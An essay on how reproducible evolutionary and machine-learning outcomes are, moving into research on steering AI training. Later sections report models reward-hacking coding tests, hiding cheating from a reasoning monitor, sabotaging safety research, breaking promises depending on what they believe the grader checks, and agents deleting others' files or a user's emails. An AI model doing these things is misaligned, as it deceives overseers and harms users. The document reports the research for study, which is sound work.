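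Competition also affected whether citrate users could persist. Blount and colleagues' 2018 review describes later work by Leon's team, which found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but that mutants growing much faster on glucose would have displaced any citrate users at that stage. The ability then became harmful for a time, and was slightly useful again only after further mutations, when competition had eased. Another laboratory has since obtained new citrate users by selecting for the ability long and intensely. The rate of one population in 12 therefore reflects the conditions of Lenski's experiment rather than a fixed property of the species.

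### A complex function in Avida

One success in 12 populations is too few to estimate a rate well. Digital organisms allow far more replays and leave a complete record of every ancestor. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU needs at least five NAND operations.

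Organisms gained energy, and so ran faster, if they performed EQU or any of eight simpler functions. The reward doubled with each extra NAND operation a function needed, from a factor of 2 for the simplest to 32 for EQU. The experimenters then withdrew some of the rewards:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
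| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU because selection did not preserve the simpler functions on which it could build. Lack of attempts does not explain the failure, since these populations tried more genomes on average than those in the first row (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was necessary, though. The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once under every set.

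When all nine functions earned rewards, EQU evolved in about half of the runs, but the route to it varied widely. The 23 successful lineages had gone through between 51 and 721 genetic changes when EQU first appeared, and their programs needed between 17 and 43 instructions to perform it. In one lineage, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so this route to EQU had depended on that mutation.

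### Networks that differ only in their seed

Neural network training is even easier to repeat, because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and everything else can stay the same. In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The training data contained few examples that would penalise a network for relying on shared words instead of grammar, so whether a network did this depended largely on chance.

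Language models trained from scratch with different random seeds can have similar overall error but make different mistakes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model, each with a different seed. The models' prediction errors had a standard deviation of only 0.008. Averaging the predictions of several such models still improved accuracy, which would not happen if they all made the same mistakes. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, produced about as much variation as changing both.

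van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs: ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Its final value was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two models would agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions. The models would give different answers to more than a third of the questions even with identical scores.

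Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in error during training and ended with unusually low accuracy.

Variation also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results from existing models trained further on standard language tasks, using five seeds. The reported variances correspond to a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points on a sentence-inference task but less than 0.3 points on recognising duplicate questions. The paper suggests that the stable results may be due to larger datasets or simpler distinctions.

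Differences between runs can reverse the apparent effect of a training method. Some researchers train a model on artificial languages before giving it ordinary text. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), three runs of the same set-up sometimes produced both gains and losses. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found more stable effects in a 3-billion-parameter model. The artificial-language training affected each category of practical task in the same direction for all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either a gain or a loss in grammar.

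Reinforcement learning has an extra source of instability, because a network's actions determine what data it learns from next. An early chance event can therefore change all of its later training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms.

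### Abilities that appear at different times

Runs that finish with the same ability may acquire it at very different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints from ten seeds at each of the PolyPythias sizes. In one test, the models had to complete a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

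The ability usually appeared suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues traced this to attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier words to use. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that passed a test into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the ability was delayed mainly because those patterns had not yet formed.

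Van der Wal and colleagues found that most runs passed through the same broad phases of training at similar times. A developer can therefore know roughly when a model will improve most without knowing when it will acquire a particular skill.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that variation between runs helps explain why abilities seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. They trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and the rest score zero. If the share of successful runs rises gradually from 40% to 60% as networks get larger, the average score rises gradually from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps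 from zero to 90%. A graph with only one run at each size may show the same jump.

Researchers reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 scored around chance level or better. A model three times as large reached that level consistently at 10%. This is good evidence of two distinct outcomes, but it mainly concerns the modest skill of answering in the required format. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the results are weaker evidence about models trained entirely from scratch.

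### Different methods for the same sum

Networks that give the same answers may calculate them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues studied addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, for example. Their networks learned to place the numbers around circles, but then used one of two methods to add them.

The "clock" method adds the angles. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is two o'clock. The "pizza" method instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling this angle gives 420° again. The pizza method has trouble when the numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle, which has no direction. In those cases the network has to rely on other circles that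 arrange the numbers differently.

Small changes to the architecture or the initial weights could lead a network to one method or the other, and some networks used several methods in parallel. Testing only the answers would not show which methods a network used.

### Similar representations in different networks

There is also evidence that networks become more alike as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became similar early in training and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry more of the content.

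*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. One of its tests measures whether two networks represent the same items as most similar. If a vision model represents a photograph of a harbour as similar to one of a ferry, a language model should represent their captions as similar too. Huh and colleagues found that better vision models matched each other more closely, and that better language models matched vision models more closely.

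Agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that about one in six of an input's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement. The score was rising, but 0.16 leaves plenty of room for networks to differ. Models trained on similar human data may also agree because of that data, rather than because there is only one good way to represent the world.

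Other criticism concerns how similarity is measured. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used a measure called CKA to compare every layer of a network with every other layer of the same network. The resulting pattern was almost identical across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. This shows that the layers relate to one another in the same way in each network, but they may still contain different features. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can also change CKA scores substantially with little change to what a network does. Nor does the same output guarantee similar internals, since the bred and trained networks that drew the same Picbreeder skull had internal patterns that looked very different.

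### Convergence in Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured convergence in evolved computer programs. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash and outlasting them. In each round, a language model rewrote warriors from a MAP-Elites archive. The aim was to beat the champions of earlier rounds, so the task changed every time. (The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.)

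In an initial comparison experiment, warriors evolved against one fixed opponent at a time. Together, the resulting warriors could beat or tie with 96.3% of 294 human-written warriors, but the average one could beat or tie with only 27.9%. Most had specialised in beating a single opponent.

The main experiment had 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors and used each champion's results as a profile of its behaviour. Over the rounds the champions became better all-rounders, and the profiles from different runs became more alike. The variation in their source code, measured with a model that turns text into lists of numbers, stayed about the same.

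The convergence in behaviour was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. Some of it may have occurred because the warriors got better at winning. Two warriors that each beat a random half of their opponents will get different results against about 50% of them, but two that each beat a random 90% will differ against only about 18%, even if their strategies are unrelated. The measure of source code can also miss similarities, because programs that look different as text may work in much the same way. The experiment therefore supports convergence in results more strongly than convergence on one strategy.

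### How many runs a rare outcome needs

Scores vary least between runs in these experiments, and behaviour varies little where the score depends on it. Mechanisms, DNA and the timing of particular skills vary much more. Selection and training can only act on differences that affect the score, so the rest depends on chance and history. Simplicity bias may make behaviour even more repeatable. But even the score may not repeat if it depends on a rare step, as it did with EQU.

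If each run independently produces a rare outcome with probability p, then n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which determines how many runs are needed to see it.

| Chance per run | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (EQU with all rewards) | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Studies of large models often use three seeds, which would miss an outcome with a 20% chance about half the time. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs were outliers, so a study with only three of those runs could easily have included neither.

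When an outcome has appeared only once, its rate is still very uncertain. One citrate-using population in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. As a rough rule, if an outcome appears in none of n runs, its rate could still be as high as 3/n. None of the 50 Avida populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, so the rate there could be as high as 6%.

Showing that a change in conditions has altered the rate takes even more runs. EQU evolved in 46% of populations with all the rewards and 34% of populations with one or two rewards missing. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, even with 410 populations in total.

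Restarting from a promising intermediate design can make a rare outcome much easier to study. Clones from the third citrate lineage produced citrate users about eight times as often as clones from the other two. But such restarts measure only the chance of success from that design, so estimating the overall rate also requires knowing how often searches reach it.

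## Attempts to forecast and steer the result

Repeated runs show how much a result varies, but developers of the largest models can seldom afford to repeat a full-size run. They therefore train smaller models first and extrapolate from their results.

The easiest number to forecast is the *loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaging over all the text gives the model's loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

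L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Increasing the parameters tenfold divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and increasing the data tenfold divides the third by about 1.9.

| Parameters | Tokens | Second term | Third term | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
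|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 15% |

The model in the last row takes 10,000 times as much computation as the one in the first. OpenAI extrapolated equally far when it predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its 2023 technical report shows that the prediction was very close.

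Predictions from these formulas are less certain for the distant future. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their version gives 1.96 for the last row instead of 1.91, but the estimated loss that would remain even with unlimited computation rises from 1.69 to 1.82.

### From the loss to particular abilities

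A loss forecast gives little information about any one skill, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0, its overall loss falls by only 0.0003.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, steady progress on single tokens looks abrupt:

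| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

This explains many of the graphs, but somebody who needs all ten tokens to be right still sees a jump, and has to forecast the accuracy on each token to know when it will come. Scoring also isn't the only source of jumps. Zhao and colleagues found jumps that arose because some runs succeeded and others failed.

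Forecasts for specific tasks have had mixed success. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI first predicted a model's loss on a task's correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They based their forecasts on small models that used about 1% of the computation of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks. On four others they were off by an average of 6.9 points, too large an error for many decisions. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

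Reinforcement learning may be easier to forecast once a run has begun. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. (2026) found that over 99% of the improvement in reasoning comes from a part of the change to each weight matrix that a single column and a single row of numbers can describe. This part grows in a nearly straight line, so they could extrapolate it from an early stretch of training. The extrapolated models kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance with up to 2.5 times less training. The tests covered 13 models and 10 algorithms, an unusually broad range. But the method forecasts a run from its own beginning, and it forecasts the score, so a model that reached that score by cheating would still confirm the forecast.

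### Changing the objective

Anyone testing a steering method also has to check whether the search has found another exploit, as Ofria's digital organisms did after his first two fixes.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried to stop a model from cheating while they trained it to write code. The model had learned tricks such as making a program exit before its tests could fail. It often stated the plan in its written reasoning, so a second model could catch the cheating by reading that reasoning. The researchers then changed the reward to penalise reasoning that the second model flagged. The flagged reasoning largely disappeared, but the model went on cheating without writing down its intentions.

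Another intervention, known as inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions and leaves the reward alone. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, the unrelated misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated on nearly every task.

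Developers can also directly reward the behaviour they want. OpenAI reported in 2026 that using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios also improved many other measures of good behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model with 20 billion parameters. They found a much weaker effect on other models, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Nobody can yet forecast the method's effect on a new model.

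### Hardening the evaluator

The exploit audit of LLM-guided evolution showed how much a stricter evaluator can change the apparent result. The evaluator does not have to cover every trick if it removes the agent's access to what the agent would exploit.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An honest agent would fail these tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made them worse at unaltered tasks, where honest agents use the tests to find their mistakes. Clearer instructions to stop when the tests were wrong also reduced cheating, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. These experiments tested finished models, and further training against the hardened evaluator could still uncover a new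 exploit.

Some evaluators reward the wrong behaviour even though their code has no bugs. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes automated scorers that check only whether an agent completed its task. Such a scorer rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Testing the existing code will not fix this, because the scorer needs a new criterion for when the agent should stop.

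### Varying the training environments

In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the reward just as reliably as seeking the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

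The fix worked because the researchers knew which two features always occurred together. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for more general rules by training agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features largely determined how the agents behaved in those environments, which gives designers some idea of which features to separate first.

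Varying the training conditions may not help against a model that predicts what its grader will reward. In the coin game, placing the coin at random makes running right score worse than fetching the coin. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well wherever the coin is, so training doesn't penalise it.

### Selecting with a model of human judgement

Open-ended searches need a way to decide which new problems are worth attempting, but trivial variations can easily satisfy simple measures. For example, an agent that can collect one piece of wood can go on to collect two, then three, and show progress each time.

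*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) uses a language model to filter out uninteresting tasks. The system measures which tasks the agent is currently improving at. It also gives the language model a list of what the agent can already do and prompts it to pick out the interesting tasks from those that remain. The agent then trains mostly on tasks that pass both tests. In a survival game padded with repetitive and nearly impossible tasks, these agents learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The researchers had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting, so the experiment shows that the language model's choices matched their judgement, but not that it could identify interesting tasks of a truly unfamiliar kind.

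OMNI's agents had little opportunity to exploit the judge, because it chose their tasks but ordinary code checked whether they had completed them. A search that maximises a judge's score for each design is much riskier, as AlphaEvolve showed when it exploited cheap language-model graders.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this risk. They treated one large model's ratings as the truth, trained smaller models to imitate them and used the imitations to select answers. If the search generates n answers and keeps the one that the imitation rates highest, the true improvement follows

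R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from typical answers, and α and β depend on the imitation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 6 answers improves the true rating by about 0.8, and choosing from about 1,400 improves it by 1.25. Searching further shrinks the improvement, which is back to about 0.8 with about 24 million answers, even though the imitation's own rating keeps rising. With larger imitations, more search was possible before the true rating began to fall. A designer who has fitted the curve can forecast roughly when to stop, but fitting it requires some access to the true rating.

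### Models that follow their grader

When a grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the developer's intent behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They first wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a copy of the model on them. In one version, the documents said that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code without any reminder of the documents. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

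R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

A positive result means that the model sided with the grader. Naming both parties matters because, when the documents described only one party's taste, the models tended to respond as if everybody else shared it.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most tests, but in three of four kinds of task it classed the user-pleasing model as slightly favouring the grader. That model had learned its role least well, so the method may not be at fault.

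They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed on the other two. Preferences changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so greater responsiveness to documents in general could not fully explain the increase.

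Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then do a task that was much easier with the tool.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was either the most or the least honest in the table, depending on what it believed the grader was checking. The 9% depended on that belief, so developers could be wrong to read it as successful steering. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

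These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training, and they may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount or type of training may explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell. The evidence is stronger for models that have learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues found that on one coding habit, a cheating version of an open model shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2.

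### Which traits does training spread?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical framework for such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework aims to explain a trait's rate, meaning how often a model shows the trait, by measuring the training pressures that raise or lower it.

The simplest pressure of this kind appears in an equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. If a round of selection keeps answers in proportion to their reward, the rate p of a trait changes by

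Δp = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/r̄

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait, r₀ of those without it, and r̄ of all answers. The numerator is the covariance between the trait and the reward. Suppose that 10% of answers take a shortcut, and that they earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.4. The overall average is 0.44, so the rate rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4/0.44, or about 8 percentage points. If no answer ever takes the shortcut, p is zero and the rate stays there however large the reward would have been. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about training in general: the reward can only evaluate behaviour that the model tries.

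Price's equation is incomplete for neural networks because an update on one task also changes the model's behaviour on others. This transfer matters for one of the framework's main predictions. Apollo Research expects that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each rewarded update raises the odds of a strategy by 10%, that training has 200 updates, and that a general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts out a million times rarer than a trick that works in one environment. With one environment, both strategies gain equally, so the habit stays a million times rarer. With four environments, each needs its own trick, so each trick is rewarded in only 50 updates while the habit is rewarded in all 200. The habit therefore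 gains on each trick by a factor of 1.1^150, or about 1.6 million, and ends up more common than any of them.

*Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this process and similarly finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. A comment on that post adds that this holds only if updates transfer between environments. Otherwise, reward-seeking has to be learned separately in each environment and loses its advantage. Varying the environments, which fixed the coin-game agent, could therefore encourage reward-seeking in a more capable model. Apollo Research reports tests of the framework on several training pipelines, but it is still unknown whether the framework can forecast the traits that a large commercial run will produce before the run starts.

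### Cheating rates across twenty models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

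Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so models from a single developer cover much of the range. A capable agent can evidently do these tasks with very little cheating, which counts against the idea that exploits are an unavoidable result of optimisation. But the models differ in size, data, training and instructions, so the comparison cannot show which of these reduced the cheating, or whether any developer could have predicted its own rate. To find out, someone would have to change one part of the training and test both versions.

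An average can also hide a concentrated failure. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. The American standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its figures.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI acknowledges that such recognition has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised that their conflict between grader and user was a test and sided with the user. A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is good evidence about those scenarios but weaker evidence about work that looks nothing like a test. A low rate also doesn't establish how much harm to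 expect. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often.

### The argument from natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no amount of care with the objective will let developers choose what a powerful AI ends up wanting. Their main analogy is human evolution. The argument has roughly these steps:

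1. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes.
2. It produced humans, who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and who use sweeteners and contraception to get them without the benefit to their genes.
3. So strong optimisation for one outcome can produce a mind that wants something else.
4. Training an AI is optimisation of a similar kind, which adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour scores well.
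5. So the training objective will not determine what the AI wants, and its wants will be hard to predict.

The first two steps are mostly sound. Natural selection has no aim, but one can still describe what it favours, and few people try to maximise their number of descendants. However, human wants have so far been compatible with growth to eight billion people, so the gap between what selection favours and what people want should not be exaggerated.

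The third step follows because it claims only that something is possible, which one example is enough to show. But one example cannot show how often it happens, and selective breeding is an example of the opposite result. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, observe that people bred wolves into friendly dogs, and that an experiment with foxes produced tame animals within 30 generations. Breeders choose parents by looking directly at the trait they want, whereas natural selection never selected for caring about genes as such, only for behaviour that happened to spread them.

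Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope answered earlier versions of the argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and in a long reply to Yudkowsky. Pope argues that evolution changes genomes, which do not contain a person's wants. A genome sets up a brain and some crude rewards, and the wants form as that brain learns. The sizes involved support this, since the human genome has about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, so AI training resembles one person's lifetime of learning much more than it resembles evolution.

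On this view, people's fondness for ice cream is what one would expect from the reward they receive. Each person who likes it has eaten it, found it rewarding and learned to want more. Their brains did not learn what to want on the savannah and only later encounter ice cream.

Pope's reply weakens the analogy. Selection and training are similar at an abstract level. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, analyse selection as a learning process and find it very efficient at gathering information about which genotypes do well. But a population can gather that information without any organism representing it as a goal, so we can't infer from this mathematical similarity what a trained network will pursue. The gap between human wants and genetic fitness is therefore a poor guide to the size of the corresponding gap in AI.

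The fifth step has two parts, and evidence from trained models now supports the first without the analogy. The coin-game agent was trained directly by gradient-based methods, without a genome, and still learned to run right. The late o3 model earned high rewards in training, yet whether it kept a promise depended on what it believed about the grader. Good training scores are therefore compatible with several different aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations, including reward-seeking, that would score about equally well, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

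The second part, that the result will be hard to predict, has less support. Langosco's agent was easy to correct once the researchers knew what had misled it, and Brown and Young found regularities in how such agents generalise. Language models also begin reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge of human concepts, which gives the designer some influence over which behaviours training will amplify. But all these corrections relied on someone noticing the fault in a system that could do little damage. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of catastrophe also requires premises about how capable AI will become and whether people could correct it in time, which cannot be established from the history of human evolution.

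### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues see a special difficulty in open-ended search, and distinguish between what the experimenter hopes for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In an ordinary search, the designer tries to describe the hoped-for result directly in the reward. In an open-ended search, the designer acts more like someone regulating an economy than someone designing a product, and the reward is usually a guess about which pressures, such as survival in a simulated world, might produce interesting results.

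In one thought experiment, two societies try to invent a technology. In the first, scientists study what they like and share everything, which produces many discoveries, some of them dangerous. In the second, a central agency decides what scientists work on and may share, which is safer but might never produce the technology. Nobody knows how much control would make a search unproductive.

Unlike many writers on AI safety, Ecoffet and colleagues don't assume that a gap between reward and result is bad. They argue that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans pursue more than reproduction. This is a fair point about human history, but it offers little reassurance about AI, since we approve of the human outcome partly because we are that outcome.

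Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that one safety approval cannot cover everything an open-ended system will ever produce. They start from the definition of Hughes and colleagues, under which such a system will always go on to produce something harder to predict. An inspector may estimate that the next artifact's expected harm is below an acceptable limit, while a later artifact exceeds it.

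That conclusion is right, but Sheth and colleagues go too far when they call such systems intrinsically unpredictable. Under the definition, that holds only for an observer who has stopped learning. An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artifact, which is an argument for continual inspection. A system can also be hard to predict without being harmful, and Day's theorem doesn't rule out answering a single question that a designer may care about, such as whether a program can reach the internet. Sheth and colleagues' leading example is also a poor fit, because the failure came from lost information rather than a search for novelty. An email agent deleted a user's messages after its memory system had discarded an instruction to ask first, which was a serious failure of control.

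Letting a system choose its own objective does make the result less predictable. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers and used the ratings as its reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with 30 seeds for each of two ways of asking for the rating. The resulting models had very different personalities. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to describe its own answer as complete and deserving full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, but it is close to the experiment Ecoffet and colleagues had recommended, in which many runs with different seeds start from the same point.

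The argument that people can guide open-ended systems rests mostly on keeping some judgement outside the search. Breeders choose the parents and OMNI filters the tasks, but neither specifies the final design. Ecoffet and colleagues also mention failures of the same approach. An attempt to breed more productive honeybees led to aggressive "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control pests became a plague without reducing the pests. Breeders of dogs and foxes could inspect each generation and stop unwanted animals from reproducing, but nobody could do this once the bees and toads had spread. This suggests that containment matters at least as much as the choice of what to select.

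Hughes and colleagues think researchers should develop safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how an open-ended system works. They consider solving the safety problems a minimum requirement for any such system, partly because people could not make good use of one they cannot understand or direct.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of control with MAP-Elites. The designer gives the search two lists of cells, one to fill with good designs and one in which no high-scoring design may appear, even briefly, during the search. In a simpler version, a robot must find as many new behaviours as possible without once hitting a wall. Comparing such a search with an unrestricted one would show how many useful designs the restriction kept it from finding.
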